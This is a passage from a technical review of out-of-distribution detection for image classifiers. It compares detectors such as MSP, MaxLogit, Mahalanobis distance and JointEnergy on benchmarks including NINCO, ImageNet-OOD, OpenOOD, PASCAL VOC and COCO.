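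Contamination also raises the FPR95 of even a perfect detector. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images should also accept about 95% of the test images with known objects. If such images make up a share $c$ of the test set, a perfect detector has an FPR95 of about $0.95c$, which is 57% for Places. Huang and Li's minimum others score had an FPR95 of 49.54% on Places, so it probably rejected many photographs that contained known objects, and these mistakes made its result look better.

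To measure the effect, Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their samples and retested a ViT. MSP's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points on Species and 19.6 on Places. The Mahalanobis method's FPR95 fell further, by 33.2 and 26.3 points, so the gap between the two detectors became clearer.

Contamination is therefore unlikely to have created MaxLogit's lead over MSP in earlier tests. Applying the same correction as for Species would increase its lead on textures in the ImageNet-1K experiment from 7 AUROC points to about 9.

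### NINCO, a hand-checked test set

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a new test set called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", in three steps:

1. Choose categories from existing collections or the web. Of the 64 categories, 35 come from Species, and others come from collections of food, scenes and objects found in nursing homes.
2. Reject a category if any reasonable reading of an ImageNet label could cover it. Sumatran orangutans don't qualify, because ImageNet has a class labeled "orangutan", even though the Latin name in that label refers only to the Bornean species.
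3. Inspect every image, with a ViT's five most likely ImageNet classes shown as a reminder. Remove the image if a known object is even partly visible or if the case is unclear.

This left 5,879 images. The researchers chose difficult as well as varied categories, so the results don't show how often a detector would fail in everyday use. For each category, they calculated the FPR95, which here is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, and then averaged the 64 results. The table gives this average for five of the 26 classifiers they tested. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and relative Mahalanobis is a variant explained below.

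| Network | Pretraining | MSP | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.9% | 37.8% | 27.5% | 31.2% |
| ViT-B | None | 69.5% | 67.7% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 47.2% | 41.1% | 49.6% | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 64.7% | 71.5% | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 72.4% | 74.3% | 85.9% | 69.5% |

MaxLogit beat MSP by 14 points on the pretrained ViT and lost by 7 on the ConvNeXt without pretraining. It did better than MSP on all nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K alone, but on only three of the twelve without extra pretraining. All of these networks sort images into the same 1,000 classes, so the similarity of the classes can't explain why the better detector varies from network to network. Differences in training, such as label smoothing, are a more likely reason.

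Which detector does better also depends on the measure. Across all 26 networks, MaxLogit accepted fewer OOD images than MSP on 16 and more on 8, with two ties. By AUROC, MSP was ahead on 19 networks and MaxLogit on 6. On one transformer, MaxLogit accepted 56.0% of OOD images, compared with 61.8% for MSP, but its AUROC was 3 points lower. This can happen when a detector gives some OOD images extremely high scores. Each accepted OOD image adds the same amount to FPR95 however high its score, but it lowers AUROC further with each familiar image it outranks.

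Even on the pretrained ViT, MaxLogit helped mainly with the easier categories. It accepted 3% of the fire extinguishers, compared with 16% for MSP. As with the held-out birds and aircraft, it didn't help with look-alikes. It accepted 95% of the chicken quesadillas, which the network tends to confuse with burritos, and 96% of the cat-faced spiders, which resemble the known barn spider. MSP accepted 86% of the quesadillas and 90% of the spiders.

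### Measuring distance between features

The Mahalanobis method accepted the fewest OOD images on the pretrained ViT. It works as follows:

1. For each class $c$, average the features of its training images to get a center $\mu_c$.
2. Measure how the features vary around these centers, and record this in a table $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix, which all classes share.
3. For a new image with features $h$, compute the distance to every center, and use the smallest:

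$$d(x) = \min_c \; (h - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

A large distance marks the image as OOD. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ adjusts for how much the features normally vary. Suppose they vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. A deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the distance in the first direction, where deviations that large are common, and 25 in the second, where they are rare.

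Relative Mahalanobis takes the original Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the image's distance to the center of all the training data, measured with a covariance matrix that ignores the classes. This reduces the influence of features that vary for reasons unrelated to class. It beat MSP on 22 of the 26 networks, while the original method beat MSP on 15. The original method on the pretrained ViT was the best combination tested, but it still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often misclassified as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which look like bagels.

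Feature-based detectors can fail on much simpler images. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of synthetic images, including all-black, all-white and gray ones, and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. On the ConvNeXt without pretraining, the Mahalanobis method accepted every black, white and gray image, whereas MSP rejected them all. The two Mahalanobis methods and ViM each failed several sets on at least 21 of the 26 networks.

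A camera fault or a covered lens could produce such an image, so these failures matter in practice. They don't affect every network, since the Mahalanobis method on the pretrained ViT rejected all the black, white and gray images. MSP also fails on some synthetic images, and on the ConvNeXt without pretraining it accepted 60.5% of another kind. A detector with a strong average on natural photographs may therefore still fail on the easiest cases.

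### New classes from the same source

NINCO removes known objects, but its photographs still come from different sources than ImageNet's. A detector might respond to differences in style or framing, a form of covariate shift, rather than to the new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to limit this shift by taking all their test images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

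Taking images from the same source makes contamination harder to avoid. The researchers removed the ImageNet-1K classes and any broader or narrower versions of them, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the category hierarchy is unreliable there and doesn't, for example, connect "herbivore" with "cattle". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, which ruled out pairs like violin and viola, and another 6 hours removing mislabeled images. The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

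To test whether detectors respond to appearance alone, Yang and colleagues ran them on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so no image should count as familiar and the AUROC should be about 50%, as it was on ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors tended to flag blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD and to treat noisy photographs and artworks as familiar. These results can only reflect how the images look.

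Trained networks showed a similar sensitivity. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a ResNet-50 still recognized it with 98% confidence. MSP scored the zoomed photograph as more familiar than 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 83.7% for the energy score and only 61.6% for ViM. All three had scored the original photograph as more familiar than more than 99% of them.

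The same pattern appeared in a larger test. At a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, MSP and MaxLogit both reject about 18% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs that the network classifies correctly. Among correctly classified images from ImageNet-R, which shows known objects in forms such as drawings, sculptures and toys, MSP rejects 41.9% and MaxLogit 58.7%. MaxLogit would therefore reject more correct answers than MSP when familiar objects look unusual.

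### Nine detectors on 13 networks

Yang and colleagues then compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. When the task is to detect new classes, a detector should accept all familiar images and reject the OOD ones. When the task is to detect errors, it should accept the images that the network classifies correctly and reject both the misclassified images and the OOD ones. The table gives the average AUROC.

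| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors, OpenImage-O | Errors, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 90.0% | 86.9% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 83.1% |
| Largest cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 88.7% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 88.3% | 81.0% |
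| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 80.4% | 65.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.0% | 59.3% | 68.7% | 55.0% |

ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the energy score, and ASH sets most features to zero and simplifies the rest. The nearest-neighbor method measures how far an image's features are from those of similar training images.

On OpenImage-O, four detectors beat MSP at recognizing new classes by 3.0 to 5.5 points, and the largest cosine beat it by 1.2. On ImageNet-OOD, no detector beat MSP by more than 0.9 points, and MaxLogit's advantage fell from 3.3 points to 0.7. Contamination can't be the main reason for the smaller gaps, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in only 4.9% of OpenImage-O.

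Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer detectors had gained mostly by reacting to covariate shift. Among the photographs on which ViM and MSP disagree most, ViM tends to flag those that look like textures, which supports this conclusion. Another possible explanation is that the classes in ImageNet-OOD are closer in meaning to the known ones than those in OpenImage-O are. The researchers looked for ImageNet-OOD classes mainly among the "sisters" of ImageNet-1K classes, which share a direct parent in the hierarchy, as a microwave and a coffee maker do. Logit scores had already lost their advantage on closely related classes in the bird and aircraft experiments, where the images came from the same dataset. OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD differ in both source and classes, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

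### Why MSP is better at finding errors

MSP had the highest AUROC for detecting errors on both test sets. On ImageNet-OOD, it beat MaxLogit by 2.8 points, even though MaxLogit was slightly better at recognizing new classes. To find out why, Yang and colleagues compared three groups of images, two at a time.

| Images that should score higher | Images that should score lower | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit |
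|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, classified correctly | OOD | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Familiar, misclassified | OOD | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Familiar, classified correctly | Familiar, misclassified | 86.4% | 77.7% |

The AUROC for new classes is an average of the results for correctly classified and misclassified familiar images, weighted by the network's accuracy $a$:

$$A = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

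At 76% accuracy, typical for a ResNet-50, this gives 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for MaxLogit. MaxLogit's entire lead comes from giving higher scores to familiar images the network misclassifies. It isn't better at separating correctly classified images from OOD ones.

That helps someone who only wants to find new classes, but not someone who wants to catch the classifier's mistakes. In the earlier ImageNet-1K example, the familiar dog's MSP of 0.33 indicates that the classifier may well name the wrong breed, while its largest logit of 12 suggests no problem. The same property that causes MSP's false alarms on look-alike classes therefore makes it useful for finding errors, as it was in Hendrycks and Gimpel's first experiments.

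Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that a detector's purpose should determine how researchers test it. They note that four fields study how to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own measures and baselines. They also say that assuming failures come only from new classes is unrealistic for most applications, because a classifier can also fail on known objects that look different. According to Yang and colleagues, four studies that tested detectors on errors, including this one, found that recent methods did no better than MSP.

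### The OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests about 40 methods under the same conditions. For ImageNet, it divides the OOD images into two groups by how well detectors do on them. The harder group contains NINCO and the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and the easier group contains the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000.

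| Detector | 200 classes, harder | 200 classes, easier | 1,000 classes, harder | 1,000 classes, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.34% | 90.13% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| MaxLogit | 82.90% | 91.11% | 76.46% | 89.57% |
| Mahalanobis | 61.93% | 74.72% | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.57% | 88.06% | 76.99% | 86.38% |
| Minimum others score | 69.84% | 80.46% | 72.85% | 82.75% |
| ReAct | 81.87% | 92.31% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
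| ASH | 82.38% | 93.90% | 78.17% | 95.74% |

On the easier images, MaxLogit's lead over MSP grows from 1.0 points with 200 classes to 4.3 with 1,000. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that large sets of classes hurt MSP more, although the network also differs between the two comparisons. On the harder images, the two detectors are within half a point of each other at both class counts. That near tie isn't entirely reliable, because 41.6% of the images in one of the two harder sets contain known objects, which shrinks any difference between the detectors.

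Huang and Li's minimum others score beat MSP by 11 points in their own experiment but does worse than MSP in all four columns here. The benchmark leaves out the SUN and Places scenes, which made up half of the original test. It also uses a different network for all 1,000 classes, whose accuracy is 72.81% after training for the method, compared with 76.18% for the standard network. Either change could explain part of the reversal.

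The minimum others score did better relative to MSP when Zhang and colleagues added altered versions of familiar images, such as corrupted photographs and artworks, which a detector should still accept. Its AUROC fell from 72.85% to 66.17%, the smallest drop of any method, while MSP's fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. It may be easier to recognize that a drawing shows some kind of animal than to recognize the breed.

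Training also affects detection. AugMix, which trains a network on randomly altered and blended versions of its images, raised MSP's AUROC on the harder images by 1.5 points, a larger gain than replacing MSP with MaxLogit. It raised ASH's AUROC by 4.0 points to 82.16%, the best result in the benchmark.

The performance of some detectors depends heavily on how the network was trained. With OpenOOD's ResNet-50, ReAct beat MSP by 1.4 points on the harder images. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with a higher accuracy of 80.4%, and with that network ReAct scored 64.6% on NINCO, compared with 81.5% for MSP. The test images overlap only in part and ReAct's settings may differ, but such a large reversal in the same type of network suggests that training is largely responsible. No detector in the benchmark was best on every dataset, and ASH and ReAct lost much of their advantage on transformers.

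### Whether a classifier can answer the question at all

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and cleaner tests won't solve the underlying problem, which is that a classifier learns only to tell its own classes apart. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it photographs of dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks with high confidence, almost the same as for real trucks.

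Features have the same limitation. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

To estimate how much information the features of larger networks contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet-1K images from those of OOD images. An ordinary detector can't do this, because it doesn't see OOD examples in advance. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed below 95%. A classifier with a curved boundary might do better than a linear one, whose boundary is flat, so this result doesn't establish their claim that the remaining error is irreducible for any method that uses these features.

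They also found that detectors use the available information poorly. When they kept only the combinations of features that best separated the familiar images from a given OOD set, the Mahalanobis method improved by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist photographs, so choosing the right features requires knowing what kind of OOD image to expect.

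One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that several detectors, including MSP and MaxLogit, did no better than guessing on the "striped" images in Textures, and they treat this as proof of misplaced confidence. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that images in this category often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the confident predictions were probably correct.

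More data doesn't remove the mismatch either. Bayesian methods try to measure uncertainty about a network's weights, which should be high for unfamiliar images. But this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar objects don't become any rarer. In an experiment with three classes, adding training data made one such method perform increasingly like an ordinary network, and detection got worse.

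Broader pretraining does help. Among the 54 networks Li and colleagues tested, MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was sharply higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the test images. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to tests that use classes from the pretraining data. On NINCO, by contrast, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear sign that pretraining helped more with categories that overlap with ImageNet-21K. Having seen the same images may matter more than having seen the same kinds of object, but neither experiment tests this directly.

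Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change or keep working despite it. A hospital that switches to a new scanner, for instance, would usually want its classifier to classify the new images rather than reject them. The researchers found that Outlier Exposure improved detection of most new classes on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

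Despite their criticism, they call MSP "still highly competitive" among existing scores. MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5% across 14 networks and three test sets. MaxLogit accepted fewer textures than MSP with all 14 networks. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP was slightly better with most networks, usually by 3 points or less. With the largest network, however, MaxLogit accepted 44.8% of the images and MSP accepted 56.2%.

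## Classifiers that assign several labels: PASCAL VOC and COCO

The classifiers discussed so far choose one class for each image, or one for each pixel of a road scene. But many photographs show several objects. A multi-label classifier decides separately for each class whether the image shows it, so it can assign several labels, or none.

Hendrycks and colleagues included classifiers that assign several labels to an image in their study of large-scale detection, using two standard datasets. PASCAL VOC has about 22,500 photographs and 20 classes, such as cars, people and animals. MS-COCO (or COCO) has 80 classes and about 164,000 photographs of everyday scenes, which typically show several objects.

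### One sigmoid per class

A multi-label classifier turns each logit into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(z_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 5 gives 99%, and a logit of −5 gives 1%. Each class's probability depends only on its own logit, so the probabilities don't have to sum to one. For example, three classes can each have a probability of 99%, or all 20 can be below 1%.

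The training loss treats each class as its own yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_{i} \Big[\, y_i \ln \sigma(z_i) + (1 - y_i) \ln\big(1 - \sigma(z_i)\big) \Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the image has label $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$ is $\sigma(z_i) - y_i$, which doesn't depend on the other classes. Training on a photograph of a dog and a car therefore pushes those two logits up and the other 18 down.

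The largest logit has a clearer meaning in a sigmoid classifier than in a softmax classifier, because adding a constant to every logit changes the sigmoid loss but not the softmax loss. If the largest logit is −4, the sigmoid classifier gives every class a probability below 2%, as it should for an image that shows none of them.

The sigmoid rises with the logit, so the largest sigmoid output and MaxLogit rank images in the same order. Choosing between probabilities and logits, which mattered a lot for softmax classifiers, makes no difference here as long as the score uses only the top class.

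### Forcing a softmax on the logits

A multi-label classifier does not output softmax probabilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that MSP "cannot naturally be applied" to it. One can still apply a softmax to the logits and take the maximum, although the classifier was not trained with a softmax.

| Image | Logits | Forced MSP | Largest sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 5 for three classes, −5 for 17 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
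| Unfamiliar image | −2 for one class, −6 for 19 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

The forced MSP ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar, while the largest sigmoid orders the two correctly. The familiar scene's three correct labels share the softmax probability, so its score can't exceed one third, and adding more known objects would lower it further. The softmax also depends only on differences between logits, so one logit that is less negative than the rest is enough to give the unfamiliar image a high score.

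Unlike the split between similar breeds of dog, this one occurs even when the classifier is certain and correct about every object.

### Results on VOC and COCO

Hendrycks and colleagues took a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, replaced its last layer with two new ones, and trained it separately on each dataset. For OOD images, they chose 20 classes from ImageNet-21K that appear in neither dataset. They also excluded ImageNet-1K classes, since the network had already learned them.

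| Detector | AUROC, VOC | AUROC, COCO | FPR95, VOC | FPR95, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 46.3% | 41.4% | 98.6% | 95.6% |
| Average logit | 47.9% | 55.5% | 98.2% | 94.5% |
| Dropout | 49.2% | 58.0% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Local outlier factor | 68.4% | 70.2% | 84.0% | 78.4% |
| Forced MSP | 74.2% | 70.7% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| MaxLogit | 90.9% | 90.3% | 35.6% | 40.4% |

In these tests, unlike the paper's others, FPR95 is probably the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. The weakest detectors have a much higher AUPR on COCO than on VOC, which makes sense if in-distribution images are the positives, because COCO has far more of them.

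Replacing the forced MSP with MaxLogit raised AUROC by 16.7 points on VOC and 19.6 on COCO, more than on ImageNet-1K or Places365. These gains mainly show that a softmax is the wrong function for a classifier trained without one. They aren't further evidence that fine-grained classes hurt MSP, because VOC has only 20 classes, most of them easy to tell apart, and its gain is nearly as large as COCO's.

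The average logit did little better than guessing because it combines evidence that some classes are present with how strongly the classifier rejects the others. If the familiar scene above had logits of −8 instead of −5 for its 17 absent classes, its average would be −6.05, lower than the unfamiliar image's −5.8, even though the classifier would be more certain about the scene.

The isolation forest measures how few random splits of the data it takes to separate one image from the others. According to the paper, the forest used the network's internal features, but Basart's thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, reports the same results for a forest built on the largest logit alone. That would help explain an AUROC below 50%, because such a forest flags both unusually low and unusually high values, including the exceptionally large top logits of some familiar images.

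The thesis also tests a method that uses the relations between labels, somewhat like KL matching:

1. Run the classifier on held-out familiar images. For each class, collect the images that get a probability above 50% for it, and average their probabilities for all classes. The result shows, for example, which objects usually accompany a dog.
2. For a new image, take every class with a probability above 50% and measure how far the image's probabilities are from that class's average.
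3. Add up these distances. A large total marks the image as OOD.

This "typicality score" had a lower AUROC than MaxLogit, at 88.1% on VOC and 88.7% on COCO. But its FPR95 was better, especially on VOC, where it was 28.1% compared with 35.6% for MaxLogit. The thesis doesn't explain how to score an image when no class passes 50%, although that should be the usual case for unfamiliar images.

### What the 20 ImageNet classes can show

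The OOD classes include dolphin, deer, raccoon, octopus, Venus flytrap, sunflower, croissant and rice. Most ImageNet photographs focus on one object, while COCO photographs show whole scenes. A detector could therefore identify OOD images by this difference in style, as some did on the ImageNet-1K test sets, and not only by their new classes.

Choosing the out-of-distribution classes by name can also contaminate the test, because their images may contain objects that VOC and COCO label. Both datasets have classes for people, dining tables and potted plants. A croissant may well lie on a table, and a Venus flytrap in a pot is a potted plant. Some of the results counted as MaxLogit errors could therefore be correct.

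### JointEnergy

MaxLogit ignores everything except the top class, even when the classifier has found four known objects. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, proposed a score that adds up the evidence from all labels:

$$S_{\text{joint}}(x) = \sum_{i} \ln\left(1 + e^{z_i}\right)$$

Each term is the energy score of a classifier with two logits, $z_i$ for "yes" and 0 for "no". The term is close to $z_i$ when the logit is large and close to zero when it is very negative, so labels that the classifier firmly rejects barely affect the sum. This avoids the problem with the average logit. The detector flags an image as OOD when the sum is low.

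There is a simple way to read the score. The classifier's probability that class $i$ is absent is $1 - \sigma(z_i) = 1/(1 + e^{z_i})$. If the labels are independent given the image, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that no known class is present:

$$P(\text{no known label}) = \prod_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{z_i}} = e^{-S_{\text{joint}}(x)}$$

For the familiar scene in the earlier example, JointEnergy is 15.1, so this chance is less than one in a million. For the unfamiliar image, the score is 0.17 and the chance is 84%. This chance is very close to what a detector needs to estimate, since Wang and colleagues define an OOD image as one with no known label.

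They justify the score differently, interpreting it as depending partly on how likely the image would be if all the labels were present, which they expect to be lower for OOD images. But no ordinary photograph shows all 80 COCO classes. Their derivation also assumes that each term measures the density of images with that label, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024) cites a later analysis by Zhang and Taneva-Popova, who found that JointEnergy is the optimal probabilistic approach but relies on the labels being independent.

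Labels in real images are often not independent. Suppose a keyboard and a mouse always appear together, and the classifier gives each a probability of 50% in a blurry image. The chance that neither is present is 50%, but the formula gives 25% because it counts the same evidence twice. JointEnergy therefore contains no information about which labels occur together, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to use joint information. The typicality score does contain this information, but it had a lower AUROC than MaxLogit.

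### Why the sum can help

Wang and colleagues compare a VOC photograph labeled dog, car, chair and person with an ImageNet photograph that the classifier mistakes for a bird. The largest score for a single label was 1.63 for the VOC photograph and 2.14 for the ImageNet one, so MaxLogit wrongly ranks the ImageNet photograph as more familiar. Summing the label scores gives 3.23 and 2.19, which corrects the order because the VOC photograph's several moderate scores add up to more than the ImageNet photograph's one high score.

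To check that the sum makes the difference, they also tested the largest term alone. Its AUROC was necessarily identical to MaxLogit's on every dataset, because each term rises with its logit. Summing the sigmoids instead of the energy terms gave a lower AUROC, 89.3% on COCO compared with 92.7% for JointEnergy. A sigmoid can't exceed 1, so a logit of 8 adds hardly more to the sum than a logit of 4. On VOC, however, the summed sigmoids wrongly accepted slightly fewer OOD images, 38.6% compared with 41.0%.

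Summing can also rank images wrongly. Suppose a classifier gives a deer, which is not a VOC class, a probability of 40% for each of cow, horse and sheep, and gives a partly hidden dog 70% for its own class. All other probabilities are near zero. JointEnergy is about 1.53 for the deer and 1.20 for the dog, so it ranks the deer as more familiar. MaxLogit ranks them correctly. The sum raises the score of an animal that partly resembles several known ones, just as it raises the score of an image with several known objects.

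In *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning*, Aguilar, Raducanu and Radeva (2025) show such failures in practice, with ImageNet photographs that JointEnergy wrongly accepted when used with a COCO classifier. Most of these images activated more than one label, although each had only one ImageNet label. They suggest that similar-looking animals, or shared backgrounds such as sky, grass and sea, could be the cause.

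### How large the gain is

Later studies repeated the comparison with other networks and test sets. Aguilar and colleagues trained their network five times with different starting weights. Zolfi, Amit and colleagues (2022) objected in *YolOOD* that photographs with a single labeled class make the test too simple. They collected images with several unfamiliar objects from Objects365, a large object-detection dataset, and NUS-WIDE, a Flickr photograph collection with 81 labels. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a COCO classifier in *EDGE* on textures and on scenes from the iSUN collection.

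The table gives the AUROC. All the MSP results must come from a forced softmax, because the largest sigmoid would match MaxLogit.

| Study | Known classes | OOD images | Forced MSP | MaxLogit | JointEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | VOC | 20 ImageNet classes | 79.3% | 89.2% | 91.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | COCO | 20 ImageNet classes | 73.7% | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | NUS-WIDE | 20 other ImageNet classes | 60.8% | 83.6% | 88.3% |
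| Aguilar and colleagues | VOC | 20 ImageNet classes | 67.3% | 88.1% | 90.9% |
| Aguilar and colleagues | COCO | 20 ImageNet classes | 64.7% | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Zolfi and colleagues | VOC | Objects365 | 88.4% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Zolfi and colleagues | COCO | Objects365 | 86.8% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Zolfi and colleagues | 20 Objects365 classes | About 200 other Objects365 classes | 84.0% | 94.3% | 95.8% |
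| Sun and colleagues | COCO | Textures | 87.6% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | COCO | iSUN scenes | 80.0% | 89.9% | 92.0% |

MaxLogit beat the forced MSP by at least 6 points every time. In the test within Objects365, the familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same dataset, and MaxLogit still led by 10 points, so a difference in style between two collections can't be the main reason for its advantage.

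JointEnergy's lead over MaxLogit is consistent but much smaller, between 0.3 and 4.7 points. It was smallest in Zolfi and colleagues' tests of the VOC and COCO classifiers, where the unfamiliar images also show several objects. Such images have more chances to activate several labels weakly, which would reduce the benefit of summing. But Zolfi and colleagues also used a different network, already trained to locate COCO objects, and MaxLogit's scores of 95% or more left little room for improvement.

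### Rare classes and changes in training

Sun and colleagues found that JointEnergy works less well for familiar images that show only rare classes. A classifier is trained on fewer examples of these classes, so it tends to give them smaller logits, and these images have no common object to raise the sum. When the researchers removed the VOC images with the most common classes from the test, detection became clearly worse on the rest.

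Training methods designed for rare classes didn't help. With textures as the OOD data, a COCO classifier had an AUROC of 95.6% when trained with the standard yes-or-no loss, 73.2% with focal loss (which had improved MSP on CIFAR-100), and 79.0% with a related loss designed for multi-label data.

The many small terms in JointEnergy may explain this. If each of the 80 COCO classes has a probability of 5%, the terms add up to 4.1, about as much as a single class at 98%. Focal loss gives less weight to answers that are already mostly right, so it may leave absent classes at such low probabilities instead of pushing them close to zero. MaxLogit would be less sensitive to these small values because it doesn't add them together.

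Sun and colleagues' own method trains on outlier images and adds two terms to the standard loss. One term lowers the predicted probability of every class on the outliers. The other widens the gap in JointEnergy between the outliers and the lowest-scoring familiar images, which often contain rare classes. On COCO, the method reduced the share of iSUN scenes wrongly accepted from 26.1% to 18.5%, with almost no loss in classification performance.

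Aguilar and colleagues instead changed the network's outputs, giving each class one number for the evidence that it is present and another for the evidence that it is absent. An unfamiliar animal may produce evidence both for and against "horse", whereas a real horse should produce little evidence against it. Their score combines both kinds of evidence over all classes, and it beat JointEnergy by only 0.3 to 0.5 points of AUROC. They computed the other scores from this same network, so the comparison doesn't show how their method compares with JointEnergy on an ordinary sigmoid classifier.

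The method in *YolOOD* comes from object detection, in which a network has to locate each object. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the image into grids at three scales. For each cell, predict whether it contains part of any known object, and which classes that object might belong to.
2. Multiply the two predictions, and keep the highest value for each class at each scale.
3. Add the three values for each class, and use the largest total as the score.

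In training, cells away from the known objects serve as negative examples, including any that show unknown objects. This lets the network learn from unfamiliar objects without a separate set of outlier images. With 20 Objects365 classes as the known classes and NUS-WIDE as the OOD data, the network wrongly accepted 12.2% of the OOD images, compared with 24.5% for JointEnergy on an ordinary classifier. Training requires a box around each known object, but in this test a separate model drew the boxes automatically.

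### Separate sigmoids when there is only one label

Sigmoids may also be useful when every image has exactly one label. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested this on photographs of apple leaves in five classes: healthy, scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. One ResNet-18 had a softmax output and used MSP as its score. Another had five sigmoids, each trained with its own binary loss, and used the largest sigmoid output as its score. Neither network was trained on OOD images.

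| OOD images | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, sigmoids | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 48.2% | 75.1% | 100.0% | 90.4% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 84.4% | 94.2% | 66.0% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 74.5% |

The sigmoids improved AUROC on all three sets, and accuracy averaged over the classes rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.2%. The softmax network did no better than guessing on cars, which fits the finding that classifiers trained in a single visual setting can fail on completely different images. The size of the gain on flowers is unclear, because the study's table gives an AUROC of 41.5% for the softmax but the text later gives 58%. The gain would be 38 points by the first figure and 21 by the second.

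The improvement came from training with sigmoids, not just from skipping the softmax when scoring. With the softmax network, the energy score, which uses the raw logits, had an AUROC of 51.6% on cars and 40.4% on flowers, about the same as MSP. Sigmoid training teaches a network to reject a class even when no other class competes with it. The study calls this training a possible stronger baseline for future work, since it requires no additional data.

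Replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class may not fix MSP's weakness when there are many similar classes. If a photograph is equally likely to show a Norfolk or a Norwich terrier, the label is "Norfolk" half the time and "Norwich" the other half. The yes-or-no loss is then lowest when both sigmoids are at 50%. With $k$ equally likely breeds, the ideal value for each is $1/k$, the same limit as for MSP. MaxLogit has the same problem with these classifiers because it ranks images in the same order as the largest sigmoid.

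The gain on five kinds of apple leaf may not carry over to a thousand classes. Huang and Li's experiment with groups of classes gives a rough check of this. A softmax over one class and "others" is a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, so their ImageNet-1K classifier with 789 groups came close to having separate sigmoids. It did slightly worse than MSP.

### Images that are only partly familiar

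None of these tests include images with one known and one unknown object, which are common. For example, a VOC classifier might be given a photograph of a dog next to a raccoon, which is not a VOC class. Wang and colleagues and Zolfi and colleagues define an image as in-distribution if it contains a known object, so a detector that accepts this photograph counts as correct even though it does not flag the raccoon.

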